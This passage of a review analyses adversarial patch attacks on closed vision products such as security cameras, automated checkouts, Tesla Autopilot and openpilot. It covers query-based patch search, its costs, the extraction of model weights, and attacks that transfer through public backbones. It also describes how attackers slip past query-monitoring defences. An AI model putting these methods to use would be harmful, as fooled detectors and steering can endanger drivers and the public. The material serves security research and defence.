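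Each additional camera raises the chance of being detected at least once. If a pattern has an independent 90% chance of evading each camera, it will evade five in a row 59% of the time and 20 in a row only 12% of the time. Cameras that run the same software will probably tend to fail on the same pattern, which would raise the chance of evading them all. But evading cameras from several makers requires a pattern that works on several unknown models, a problem Swearingen says he is still trying to solve.

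Operators can also run newer software on recorded footage, so a pattern has to defeat both the version running on the day and any later version used on the stored video. Someone who wore a successful pattern to a protest could become searchable months later if the recording still exists and an updated detector recognises what the old one missed.

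## How much does an attacker gain by querying the target?

In most tests so far, the attackers made their patches on public models and learned only at the end whether the patches worked on the product. An attacker who sees the target's outputs while making a patch can correct it if it is failing. But each query takes time or costs money, and the operator of an online service can see every query.

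### How answers can replace gradients

When the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate its gradient. Let *S(p)* again be the average score for the attacker's goal when patch *p* is in the picture. The attacker tries *m* small random changes to the patch and sees how each one affects the score. The estimated gradient is then

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{S(p+\sigma u_i)-S(p)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

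where *u<sub>i</sub>* is a random pattern of pixel changes and *σ* is its size. Patterns that raised the score pull the patch towards them, and patterns that lowered it push the patch away. The estimate is rough, and larger patches need more trials because there are more pixels to adjust.

With hard-label access, the system returns only a label, without a score. The attacker can instead paste the patch into many images and use the number that receive the wanted label as a rough score. This number changes only when an image gains or loses that label. If no image is close to receiving it, the number stays at zero and the attacker can't tell which changes to the patch help.

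A universal patch takes more queries than a patch for a single image because the attacker has to test each change on several images. If each improvement requires testing 20 changes on 100 images, it takes 2,000 queries, so a limit of 50,000 queries allows only 25 improvements. Using fewer images takes fewer queries, but the patch may then fail on new images. A change that helps on one image may also hurt on another.

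*BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared a universal patch with a patch that had to work on only one image, using the same search to make both. The targets were two public models: Monodepth2, which estimates distance, and FlowNet2, which estimates motion between two video frames. The table shows the average error each patch caused.

| Queries | Distance error, universal | Distance error, one image | Motion error, universal | Motion error, one image |
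|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 m | 3.2 m | 2.1 pixels | 2.1 pixels |
| 10,000 | 2.4 m | 9.1 m | 2.3 pixels | 13.1 pixels |
| 30,000 | 12.3 m | 24.2 m | 2.9 pixels | 41.6 pixels |

After 30,000 queries, the universal patch caused half as much distance error as the single-image patch and about a fifteenth as much motion error. How much less effective a universal patch is therefore depends heavily on the target.

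Object detectors seem to follow the same pattern. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the detector's confidence scores to design a separate patch for each image. On YOLOv5, the patch suppressed the main object in 77.5% of images. The paper compares its query count with the roughly 110,000 queries that an earlier universal patch needed. Its text gives a median of 49 queries per image, about two thousand times fewer, but its results table lists 1,079, about a hundred times fewer. Both ratios are only rough guides, because the two attacks had different targets and measures of success.

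Attacks on single images can also work without scores. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) attacked detectors using only the position and label of each bounding box, information that some products display.

### What HardBeat achieved with labels alone

*Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (Hogan and Kailkhura, 2018) studied how to find a universal change to the whole image from labels alone. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) did the same for patches with a method called HardBeat. HardBeat improves a patch through trial changes, as described above, but it also records earlier patches that did well and sometimes resumes the search from one of them. It gives more weight to images on which the trial changes are helping.

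Tao and colleagues first tested HardBeat on public types of model that they ran themselves. Each patch covered just under 5% of the image and had to make the model mistake one category for another, such as cats for dogs. The search used 100 images and up to 50,000 queries. The success rate is the share of new images from the first category that the model assigned to the second when the patch was added.

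Six of the models had ten categories each, which gives 90 pairs of original and target category. Depending on the model, HardBeat passed 50% success on 21 to 35 pairs and 90% on 3 to 12. On two classifiers of German traffic signs, with half the query budget, it passed 50% on 16% and 24% of the 1,806 pairs. The attack therefore failed at least half the time on most pairs. For some, no random change ever produced the target label, so the search had nothing to guide it. Attacks that used the weights also had limited success on these pairs, so the pairs may be harder to confuse by any method.

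Using fewer images made the patches worse. On one model, HardBeat passed 50% on 25 pairs with 100 images, but on only 12 pairs with ten.

The researchers then attacked classifiers on two commercial platforms, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, using only ten images and 240 queries per patch. They compared HardBeat with HSJA, an older label-only method that they adapted to make patches.

| Platform | HSJA, average | HardBeat, average | HardBeat, range across ten pairs |
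|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 60% | 74% | 57–90% |
| Clarifai | 53% | 74% | 54–93% |

These results are weaker evidence about commercial products than the platform names suggest. Tao and colleagues attacked classifiers that they had Azure and Clarifai train on a public collection of small photographs of house-number digits, not the labelling services the platforms offer their customers. The platforms kept the weights private, but the attackers had chosen the training data and knew all ten labels, and nobody else used the classifiers. Each patch was made for one pair of digits and one position in the image, so it was universal only in a narrow sense. The test was also entirely digital.

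The choice of pairs may also have raised the averages. On the researchers' own digit classifiers, HardBeat passed 50% on only about a third of the pairs, even with 50,000 queries. On the platforms, it passed 50% on all ten pairs with 240 queries, enough to try 24 patches on all ten images. Tao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the pairs, and every patch on Clarifai aimed at a three or a four. They may have picked easily confused pairs, or the platforms' classifiers may have been easier to fool. A short search can find some weaknesses, but the 74% is not an estimate for a pair chosen at random.

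The test also does not show how much the queries added, because Tao and colleagues did not try an ordinary patch or one made on a surrogate against the same classifiers. The result may not carry over to larger pictures. When Cheng and colleagues adapted HardBeat to a model that estimates distances in driving scenes, it caused an error of 3.9 metres after up to a million queries, while their own method caused a 70-metre error. However, HardBeat was not designed for that task.

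### BadPart and Google's portrait model

Cheng and colleagues designed BadPart for models that return a number for every pixel, which gives an attacker much more information than a label. It improves one small square of the patch at a time and concentrates on the areas where the patch already causes the largest errors.

They also tried it on what they describe as a Google online service that estimates depth in portraits. They used ten portraits and 50,000 queries to make a patch that covered about 2% of the picture. It reduced the estimated distance by 43.5%, from 0.431 to 0.243, measured only in the area under the patch. They give these values in centimetres, but the model's output runs from 0 to 1 by default, so the values are probably relative distances.

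This model was not closed, so an attacker could have downloaded it instead of treating it as a black box. According to TensorFlow's developer guide, *AR Portrait Depth*, the model runs on the user's own device and sends no data to a server. TensorFlow's public software package *Depth Estimation* includes the model, and Google's announcement, *Portrait Depth API* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), explains how to install it.

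Cheng and colleagues used only the model's outputs, so they tested whether the search works without gradients, but not whether it works against a service whose operator can limit or watch the queries. They note that the portrait model had no rate limit and that the attack took less than four hours, as expected for a model that runs in the attacker's own browser.

### Using a few queries to steer a surrogate

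An attacker can save most of these queries by letting surrogates do the detailed work. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, introduced a method called BASES that begins with up to 20 public classifiers. For an image *x*, it computes an altered version that fools them all, giving each classifier *f<sub>i</sub>* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*:

$$x^*(w)=\arg\min_{x'}\sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\,L\big(f_i(x'),y^*\big)$$

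*x′* is a slightly altered copy of *x*, *y\** is the label the attacker wants, and *L* measures how far a classifier is from giving that label. The attacker sends *x′* to the target. If the attack fails, they raise or lower one weight, compute a new image and keep the version that brings the target closer to *y\**. The search covers only 20 numbers instead of the many thousands of pixel values in a picture.

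Cai and colleagues' results show how much queries add to transfer, because the first image they send weights the surrogate models equally and uses no information about the target. On the public classifier VGG-19, this first image produced the wanted label in 54% of cases, and the rate rose to 96% within 50 queries. In a test on a large vision transformer, which differed from most of the surrogates, the attacker saw only labels, so they prepared further versions of the image in advance on another model and tried them one by one. This raised the rate from 18% to 63%.

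On Google Cloud Vision, BASES changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries each. StyLess, which did not use queries to steer the attack, changed the top label 85.2% of the time. The two attacks differed in other ways, so the gap between them does not measure what the queries added, but transfer alone can evidently succeed often when any new top label counts. Queries may help more when the attacker wants a particular label, as in the test on VGG-19.

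BASES alters the whole image and starts over for each new one. A version for universal patches would have to test each set of weights on several images and could change fewer pixels in each. Cai and colleagues did not try this. Mao and colleagues found that in attacks without queries, no family of surrogates worked best on every platform. BASES still addresses that problem, because with a few answers from the target, an attacker no longer has to guess which surrogates to rely on.

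### Does training a copy help?

An attacker can also use the target's outputs to train a new surrogate instead of steering existing ones. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, for shops that use cameras to recognise products at an automated checkout. A patch that hides a product could help a thief, and one that makes the system detect a product that isn't there could cause errors in the stock count.

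The target was a YOLOv5 detector that the researchers had trained themselves on pictures of snacks or fruit. They trained a second, larger YOLOv5 model to reproduce its outputs, then made patches on this copy. They also made patches on Faster R-CNN as an ordinary surrogate. For hiding attacks, the table gives the share of objects in the test images that disappeared. For appearing attacks, it gives the number of false products divided by the number of objects present.

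| Patch made on | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 34–39% | under 1% |
| Faster R-CNN, without queries | 50–56% | about 1% |
| The copy | 62–72% | 11–21% |
| The target itself | 91–95% | 33–48% |

The copy produced better patches than Faster R-CNN, especially for appearing attacks, and Na and colleagues conclude that repeated queries can make these attacks considerably more dangerous. But their experiment cannot show that the queries caused the improvement, because the copy belonged to the same family as the target and Faster R-CNN did not. In the TPatch tests, patches also transferred better between related detectors, even though nobody had trained a copy.

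The copy probably learned little from the target that was not already in the data. The target's average precision was above 0.99 out of 1, so its outputs must have been almost the same as the correct labels. A YOLOv5 model trained on the correct labels might have produced equally good patches without any queries. Testing such a model would have separated the effect of copying the target from the effect of using the same architecture.

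A real attacker would also have less information. Na and colleagues trained the copy on the same pictures as the target, and a shop would not publish those pictures. They do not report how many queries this took. A customer may also see only a receipt, not the boxes the detector draws. The researchers built a shelf with a camera to test printed patches, but all their tests with the copy were digital. The results are better evidence that a surrogate from the right model family is useful than that an attacker can build one by watching a checkout.

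### What do the queries cost?

Cao and colleagues argue that query attacks are usually expensive because they need extensive access. This is true for cars but not necessarily for online services. For online services, the table assumes a price of $1 per thousand images and a limit of one query per second. Prices vary between services, but even a price ten times higher would not change the conclusion. For a car, the table assumes each drive past the sign takes three minutes, including the return to the starting point.

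| Search | Queries | Price online | Time online | Time with a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES on Google Cloud Vision, per image | 3 | under 1 cent | 3 seconds | 9 minutes |
| HardBeat on Azure or Clarifai, per patch | 240 | 24 cents | 4 minutes | 12 hours |
| HardBeat on local models, or BadPart, per patch | 50,000 | $50 | 14 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Earlier universal patch for a detector | 110,000 | $110 | 31 hours | 5,500 hours |

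The price of queries is a minor obstacle to attacking an online service. Making a HardBeat patch for each of the 90 pairs of categories would take 4.5 million queries at the full query budget, or $4,500 at the assumed price, but most attackers need only one pair that works.

2,500 hours of road testing is more than a year of full-time work, and the search would take even longer because the attacker would have to print each new version of the patch. The light would also change between drives, so a different result might not be due to the patch. A dashboard also gives very little information. Most of the patches tried on the four production cars failed in every run, so a search that started from one of them would probably get the same result after every small change, and the attacker wouldn't learn how to improve the patch. Cheng and colleagues consider query-based patch search in the physical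 world an unsolved problem.

A driver can still use a few trials to choose between finished patches, as an attacker with access to Car 2 could have done. This is a much more realistic way to query a car than a search that adjusts the patch's pixels.

### Buying the product to test it

An attacker who buys or rents the product can test patches in private. The maker cannot limit the number of trials and may never learn about them. If the attacker could show the device a new image every ten seconds, 50,000 queries would take just under six days. Neither HardBeat nor BadPart was tested this way, and the 31 million tests behind noRecognition used open detectors, which run much faster than a physical camera.

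An attacker who owns the device may also see more than a label. Cheng and colleagues cite hackers who extracted the distance estimates that a Tesla computes from its cameras, and the team that tested the wrapped car seems to have seen the Flock camera's confidence scores. With scores or distances, an attacker can search far more efficiently than with a dashboard that shows only a detected sign or nothing.

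Private testing also has limits. The purchased device must run the same model as the target, and a software update can change the model on either one. A patch that works on a screen indoors may fail when printed and placed outside. Some products are also hard to obtain, as IPVM found when it tried to buy Flock's, though cheap home cameras and common rental cars are not.

### Can an operator detect the search?

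The operator of an online service can look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives, because in most single-image attacks the attacker sends thousands of slightly different versions of the same picture. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes the usual defence, called stateful detection, in which the service stores past queries and compares each new one with the most similar entry. Blacklight, a well-known version from 2022, divides each image into segments, reduces them to short codes and flags a query whose codes match those of an earlier one.

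In two tests, Blacklight detected almost none of the queries used to make universal patches. When Tao and colleagues ran it during their attack on Clarifai, it flagged an average of 0.2% of the queries. They had varied the images between queries to avoid detection, and the patches succeeded in 70% of cases, down from 74% without the variation. Cheng and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of BadPart's queries, even after 800,000. A universal patch takes more queries to make because it has to work on many images, but using many images also makes the queries look less alike. In both cases, the researchers who developed the attack ran the test, and nobody had adapted Blacklight to look for patches.

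*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that simple comparisons also cause false alarms, because honest customers sometimes send very similar pictures. A customer who uploads frames from a fixed surveillance camera, for example, could look like an attacker. The paper also points out that attackers can adjust their queries to stay just below the similarity threshold.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, propose a defence that collects similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores for them depend on one another over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, so the scores should be linked, whereas Lee and colleagues expect scores for ordinary surveillance frames to be independent. In their tests, the defence detected up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most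 6% of harmless ones, compared with 42% for an earlier defence. It also withstood OARS, an attack designed to get around stateful detection.

A false-alarm rate of 6% is still high for a large service. If one sequence in a thousand came from an attacker, the operator would receive about 60 false alarms for every real one. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, so that no account contains the whole sequence.

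Lee and colleagues tested the defence against four standard attacks that each alter a single image, so it is unclear how well it would work against a universal patch. It might do better than Blacklight, because a patch search, like those attacks, reacts to earlier answers. But the second stage can examine only the queries that the first stage has recognised as similar. The first stage may recognise the queries in a patch search, because it looks for the best-matching parts of two images and every image contains nearly the same patch. However, Blacklight also compares parts of images, and it missed almost all of HardBeat's queries.

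An operator can inspect each image for a patch instead of studying the sequence. SentiNet does this, and its developers reported that it detected 98.5% of patches made with the target's weights. In Tao and colleagues' test, its accuracy on HardBeat patches was only 51%. They think patches made from labels alone have a weaker link to the category the attacker wants, so SentiNet has less to detect.

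Stateful detection is most useful against attacks that make many queries. An attack like BASES, which needs about three queries per image, gives the detector hardly any query history to analyse. Someone who tests patches on their own device sends the operator no queries.

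## What changes when the attacker has the deployed model's weights?

Someone who owns a device can test patches on it, and may also be able to copy the model out of it. With the weights, the attacker can optimise a patch directly on the target, using the exact gradient of the score *S(p)*,

$$\nabla_p S=\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial p_1},\ \frac{\partial S}{\partial p_2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\partial S}{\partial p_n}\right)$$

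where *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>* are the colour values of the patch's pixels. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels in three colours has 30,000 of these values. An attacker limited to queries would have to change them one at a time to measure the same thing, which would take more than eight hours at one query a second. With the weights, a single calculation on an ordinary computer gives all 30,000 at once.

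Having the weights can make patches much more effective. In Na and colleagues' digital tests for automated shops, patches made on the target model itself hid nearly all the products, while patches made on a different public model hid about half.

### Obstacles that remain

An attacker who has the weights still doesn't know exactly how a patch will appear to a camera on the street. An optimiser can average over guesses about printing, light and distance, but the guesses may be wrong. Kalidasu and Ganapathy knew the weights of the plate reader they attacked, yet their printed surround was about a third less effective outdoors than it was digitally. Conditions are hard to control even in a simple test. Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h and say they could not strictly control the weather, the light or the exact positions of the car and the pedestrian.

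The weights also don't include the rest of the product. Wang and colleagues calculated that a car's memory of signs it had already detected was enough to defeat some white-box hiding attacks almost completely.

A universal patch may also be too limited to exploit a weakness that the weights reveal. In *Off the Rails*, a universal patch lowered the performance of the driving planner GTRS-Dense by at most 3.3%, although the same planner did badly when the attacker could alter the whole image. The paper attributes the small effect to the constraints on a universal patch rather than to general robustness in the planner.

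### What did Tencent's researchers use from the Tesla?

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes the best-known attack on a closed driving system by people with access to its software. The researchers had full control of the Autopilot computer in a Tesla Model S running software from 2018, and they found the car's software image unencrypted.

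The researchers treated Tesla's network as a black box rather than using its weights to calculate gradients, because Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to 8-bit integers and compiled some of its layers into private code. They fed it images on the car's own computer, read its internal scores and searched for changes to the images that moved those scores. Each trial took at least a second, which ruled out the slower search methods. This was query access, though with much more detailed output than a driver would see.

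| Attack | Use of the car's network | Result outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the wipers in dry weather | Search guided by the network's rain score | An image on a television screen started the wipers |
| Hiding a lane line | Search guided by the lane detector's output | Patches removed the left line from the car's display |
| Creating a false lane | Check that the network reported a lane in an altered photograph | Small stickers at a junction led the car towards the oncoming lane |
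| Steering with a gamepad | None | The researchers steered the car remotely |

Only the gamepad attack required breaking into the victim's car. For the other three, the researchers needed a car of their own to develop the attack, but the victim's car could be unmodified.

The wiper attack shows how hard it can be to make a digital attack work physically. In the digital version, the rain score rose from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers needed only about 0.25 to start. Confining the changes to a patch lowered the score but kept it above that threshold, and the researchers could not reproduce the patch physically. They then searched again with a screen in front of the real car, so that each trial included the camera. Fine random noise on the screen barely raised the score, probably because the camera could not resolve it, so they had to use a coarser texture.

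The lane results favour the defender more than headlines about the stickers suggest. The researchers thought that even the smallest patches that hid a lane line were too conspicuous for a driver to miss, and they concluded that the lane detector was robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. A detector that accepts a broken line as a lane may also accept a few stickers, and the false-lane attack exploited this. That attack is the most worrying of the camera attacks, but the researchers do not describe using an optimiser to design the stickers, so it is weak evidence about adversarial patches. They also do not say how many trials they ran.

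Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside a summary of the work. Tesla said that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that they could easily override Autopilot if it followed a false lane. It also said that it had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack before the lab reported it. The point about the television is fair, but whether a driver could easily override Autopilot depends on having time to react, which a later study measured for another system.

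### openpilot and the Dirty Road Patch

The company comma.ai publishes its openpilot software, including the driving models, so an attacker does not need to extract them. It also sells a camera unit that runs openpilot in ordinary cars. Chen and colleagues write that openpilot had more than 10,000 users in 2025 and supported over 300 car models.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, used the model's weights to attack openpilot's lane centering, which steers the car along the middle of its lane. Their patch looks like repaired road with dirt on it and makes the detected lane lines bend to one side. Because openpilot limits how fast the steering can turn, fooling a single frame at 45 mph moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to work across consecutive frames as the car changes course and sees the road from new positions, so the researchers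 included a simple model of the car's movement in the optimisation.

That model mattered as much as the weights. With a patch area 36 metres long, the full method made the car leave its lane in every scenario. A version with the same weights that instead averaged over random views of the patch in a single frame succeeded in 50%. With a 12-metre area, the rates were 66% and zero. The researchers also tried painting false lane lines, a stronger form of Tencent's sticker attack, on roads that already had real ones. This succeeded in 54% of scenarios at 36 metres and 2.5% at 12.

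They tested the road patch in four ways, and no single test combined a printed patch with a moving car.

| Test | Patch | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Digital | Calculated movement | Left the lane in 97.5–100%, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Model road at 1:12 scale | Printed | None; a real openpilot camera on a tripod | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch |
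| Driving simulator, 360 runs | Digital | Simulated | Hit a barrier or a truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry, 10 runs | None; the team fed the errors into openpilot | Real | Hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in every run |

The printed test is good evidence that the pattern still works when printed and seen through openpilot's own camera. The steering command stayed between 20° and 25° to the left under 12 lighting conditions. But the brightest condition, about 1,200 lux, matches a cloudy midday, and bright sunlight is roughly a hundred times stronger. The camera also stood still, so the test did not include vibration or motion blur.

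The Camry test shows what would happen if the patch had its intended effect on a real road. Without the injected errors, the car avoided the boxes in all ten runs. With them, its automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in only half the runs, on average less than half a second before impact. Sato and colleagues point out that, according to the Camry's manual, automatic braking activates only when a collision is very likely. Cardboard may also be harder for the car's sensors to detect than a concrete barrier. Either way, the result is a reason not to rely on the simulations by Chen and colleagues, in which automatic braking prevented some accidents from steering errors.

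The 0.9 seconds also weakens Tesla's argument about the driver. Sato and colleagues allow a driver 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver who waited for the car to swerve would usually be too late. A driver could take over on seeing the patch, but few people in an online survey of 100 said they would. For the two less visible versions, fewer than 15% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about as many as for a plain road patch. People may behave differently on the road than when looking at still pictures, but the survey gives little reason to count on drivers noticing the patch.

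However, the Dirty Road Patch is not universal, because Sato and colleagues made a separate patch for each stretch of road and each direction, using footage recorded there. Each patch was 5.4 metres wide and usually 24 to 36 metres long, which makes it much harder to place unnoticed than a sticker on a sign. It also works only against cars that run openpilot. The study is strong evidence that public weights let an attacker design a precise attack on a deployed product, but much weaker evidence that a single pattern could work in many places.

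Sato and colleagues tried five ways of cleaning up the camera image, but the attack still succeeded in at least 99% of scenarios whenever the defence left normal driving unaffected. A defence that examined the network's own uncertainty did better. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports that in simulation it reduced the car's sideways movement, which was 0.8 to 1.2 metres without the defence, by 55% to 91%. A 55% cut to the largest movement would leave about half a metre, which by Sato and colleagues' measurements is enough to cross the line on a narrow local road but not on a highway.

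### What did later versions of openpilot change?

The original attack targeted lane lines, and openpilot has since stopped steering by them. In 2021 the company began shipping models that had learned to drive without lane lines, according to its release note *openpilot 0.11*. Since version 0.9.6, the model has directly predicted how sharply the car should turn, according to *openpilot 0.9.7*. *openpilot 0.10* introduced a new architecture, and the model in version 0.11 learned entirely inside a simulator that is itself a neural network.

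A patch from 2020 may well fail on these models, but the change is not a defence. The new models still rely on camera images to steer, their weights are still public, and an attacker can target the predicted turn instead of the lane lines. A network that works without lane lines can still be vulnerable. In *Beyond Crash*, patches on a phone screen made a small test vehicle with an end-to-end driving model steer an average of 20.5° to the left or 13.1° to the right, depending on the patch.

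No study described here has tested an actual patch on a recent version of openpilot. Chen and colleagues simulated version 0.9.7, but they injected steering errors based on Sato and colleagues' study of the older lane detector, so their results cannot show whether a patch can still cause such errors.

Openpilot's road-safety record is a separate matter, though it shows what is at stake when the software fails. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the US regulator opened an investigation in September after cars hit stopped vehicles. These crashes involve a different kind of failure from leaving the lane, and an investigation does not establish that the software was at fault.

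### How obtainable are closed weights?

Most makers do not publish their models, so an attacker would have to extract the weights, which is possible only if the product contains the model. Phone apps, cars and cameras that process video on board do contain it. An online labelling service keeps its weights on its own servers, and buying an account does not give access to them.

Phone apps have been the easiest source of model weights. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), by Sun and colleagues, is a large survey of Android apps. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the survey found that 41% of apps that used machine learning did not protect their models, and the researchers could still extract models from 66% of those that did. Models could therefore be obtained from about four in five of these apps. Anyone can download an app, so the attacker needs only a phone. *THEMIS* (2025) cites two other studies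 that found most models in apps unprotected. But these surveys cover apps of many kinds, so their results are weak evidence about cars or security cameras.

An attacker who extracts a model file may still be unable to use it, as the Tesla case showed. NeuroDeX reports that an automated tool called DeMistify ran about 83% of the models it took from apps. Running a model gives the attacker unlimited private queries, but computing gradients requires the network's structure and weights in a usable form. NeuroDeX is part of a line of research on recovering these from compiled programs, so the obstacle that stopped Tencent's researchers in 2019 may be smaller now.

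Extracting weights from specialised hardware takes more effort. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered the parameters of real-world image networks from Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers that many companies build into products. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attacker needs physical access to the board, must already know the network's architecture and must be able to choose its inputs. The measurements took about ten days. Someone who bought a closed camera would normally have to work out the architecture first. Weights can therefore leak from a chip even when the software keeps them secret, but this attack is far from a routine way to copy a product.

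Tesla has made its weights harder to get since 2018. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the abstract of a talk at a German hacker congress, describes a hardware attack that gave the speakers full control of the Autopilot computer and let them extract code and user data. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, then examined the next generation of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. Tesla encrypts the weights on the newer computer and decrypts them only inside protected memory.

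With physical access to the circuit board, Kühnapfel and colleagues again took control and found that Tesla had added no new protection against this kind of attack. They list the key that encrypts the weights among the secrets an attacker can extract, though the chip's most basic keys seemed safe. Their slides do not show any decrypted weights. Their work is strong evidence that Tesla's weights are at risk, but it does not prove that anyone outside the company has a complete working copy. They also warn that opportunities for outside analysis are shrinking, which would make it harder for independent researchers, as well as attackers, to look for weaknesses.

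Much less is known about surveillance cameras. If the noRecognition project's person detector did come from camera firmware, it was possible to obtain at least one camera maker's model. But the project's patterns still failed against it in many digital trials.

### One extraction, many devices

Extracting the weights takes skill, equipment and a device to experiment on, which rules out most people who might want to misuse a patch. But this protects a product less than it seems to, because only one person has to succeed. Cars or cameras that run the same software version normally have the same weights, so an attacker can use one extracted copy to design patches against all of them. Whoever extracts the weights can also share them with people who could not extract them.

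Updates limit how long a copy stays accurate. When Sato and colleagues built their patches separately for three versions of openpilot, they succeeded in 97% of scenarios on average. Patches built on one version and tried on another succeeded in 63%. If a share *q* of the cars still runs the version that the attacker copied, the expected success rate is

$$R = 0.97\,q + 0.63\,(1-q)$$

The attacks' success rate is 80% when half of the cars have moved to another version, and 66% when only a tenth still run the old one. So updating the model made these attacks less reliable but didn't stop them. The three versions differed considerably in design, but all detected lane lines. A more fundamental change, such as openpilot's later move away from lane lines, could bring the success rate after an update much closer to zero.

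An update can also close the route by which the attacker got in. In a 2018 release, Tesla fixed the software flaw that Tencent's researchers had used. A weakness in the chip is harder to repair in cars already on the road, and an attacker who can exploit it may be able to extract each new model. If the model ships in an app, the attacker can download the new version. Attackers can get openpilot's new weights on the day of release, often before every customer has installed them.

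## Do shared public models make closed products easier to attack?

An attacker may not need to extract a product's weights if its maker started from a model that anyone can download. Training a vision model from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so many developers start with a pretrained backbone, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. They then add their own layers to turn the features into labels or boxes. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that Google and Meta have both released such backbones. A closed product built on one of them might keep only its last few layers secret.

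### What can a product inherit?

Such a product computes

$$f(x)=h(B(x))$$

where *x* is the picture, *B* is the public backbone and *h* stands for the maker's own layers. If the maker trains only *h*, the attacker can compute exactly the same features as the product. They can't tell which label *h* will give, but they can look for a change to the picture that moves its features as far as possible from their original values. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, call this a backbone attack and measure the movement as

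$$L(x,x')=1-\cos\big(B(x),B(x')\big)$$

Here *x′* is the altered picture, and the cosine equals 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction. When *L* is large, *h* receives features that could belong to a quite different picture, so it probably gives a wrong answer whatever task the maker trained it for.

Fine-tuning the whole model changes *B* as well, so the attacker's copy no longer matches. Zhou and colleagues show how this can undo an older attack, which moves pictures out of their own category in the backbone's features. Fine-tuning shifted the boundaries between categories, so the finished classifier labelled the pictures correctly again. The researchers designed their own attack to move pictures much further, so that such a shift would matter less.

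Adding layers without retraining the backbone leaves the shared part unchanged. Compression, which rounds the weights so that a model runs on a cheaper chip, changes the features only a little, so it should protect less than full retraining, although Arakelyan and colleagues did not test it. Tencent's researchers could not compute gradients with Tesla's compressed network, but an attacker who knew which public model a compressed network came from could compute them with that model instead.

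A product may also share an architecture with a public model but none of its weights, or share only some training pictures. A shared architecture may give an attacker little help. In Wang and colleagues' stop-sign study, an image made to fool one pretrained version of Faster R-CNN rarely fooled another. Saying that a camera "uses YOLO" is therefore ambiguous. The maker may have installed the public weights unchanged, fine-tuned them, or trained the same architecture from scratch on private footage, and an attacker would face a very different task in each case.

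### Experiments with known backbones

Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from each piece of knowledge about the target. They adapted 21 public backbones to four image classification datasets, two of small general photographs, one of pets and one of flowers. They added one or three layers to each backbone and trained either those layers alone or all the weights, which produced 352 models. They then tested each model against attacks built using other models with the same backbone, in about 20,000 comparisons.

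The attacks weakened most when the surrogate and the target differed in how much of the model had been retrained. Differences in training images weakened them less, and the number of added layers hardly mattered. When the target's maker had trained only the last layers, attacks from a surrogate succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks. When the maker had retrained all the weights, the attacks were much weaker, and knowing more about the target helped very little. The attacks also did worse on pets and flowers than on general photographs, so specialised products may be harder to attack.

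The backbone attack outperformed almost all the surrogate attacks, even though it uses no knowledge of the maker's layers or training pictures. The paper reports that it worked well even on fully retrained targets. In a separate test with one ResNet-50 backbone, having the backbone's weights helped the attacker at least as much as knowing everything about how the target was trained but not its weights. Naming the backbone may therefore help attackers more than revealing the training data would.

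These results probably overstate the danger a patch poses to a product. All the attacks altered the whole picture, which disturbs the features everywhere at once. The measure of success counts every wrong answer, including any that the model would have given for the unaltered picture. Arakelyan and colleagues also describe their attack as stronger than a query attack, but they allowed the query attack only ten queries per picture. They note that such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

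Zhou and colleagues developed AdvEncoder, a universal attack that makes either a patch or a whole-image perturbation from a public backbone, without using the product's task or training data. They tested it on fourteen backbones that had the same architecture but were trained by different methods. In one set of tests, the whole-image version succeeded in 84% of cases on average when the finished classifier sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and in 53% for another collection, STL-10. The attacker had also used CIFAR-10 to make the perturbation, which may partly explain the higher figure. Even on CIFAR-10, success ranged from 57% to 94% depending on the backbone, so a product's exposure depends on which public model its maker chose.

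Lacking suitable pictures seems to be a small obstacle for an attacker. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) compared five universal attacks on models with public backbones and found that the set of pictures used to make an attack had little effect on its success.

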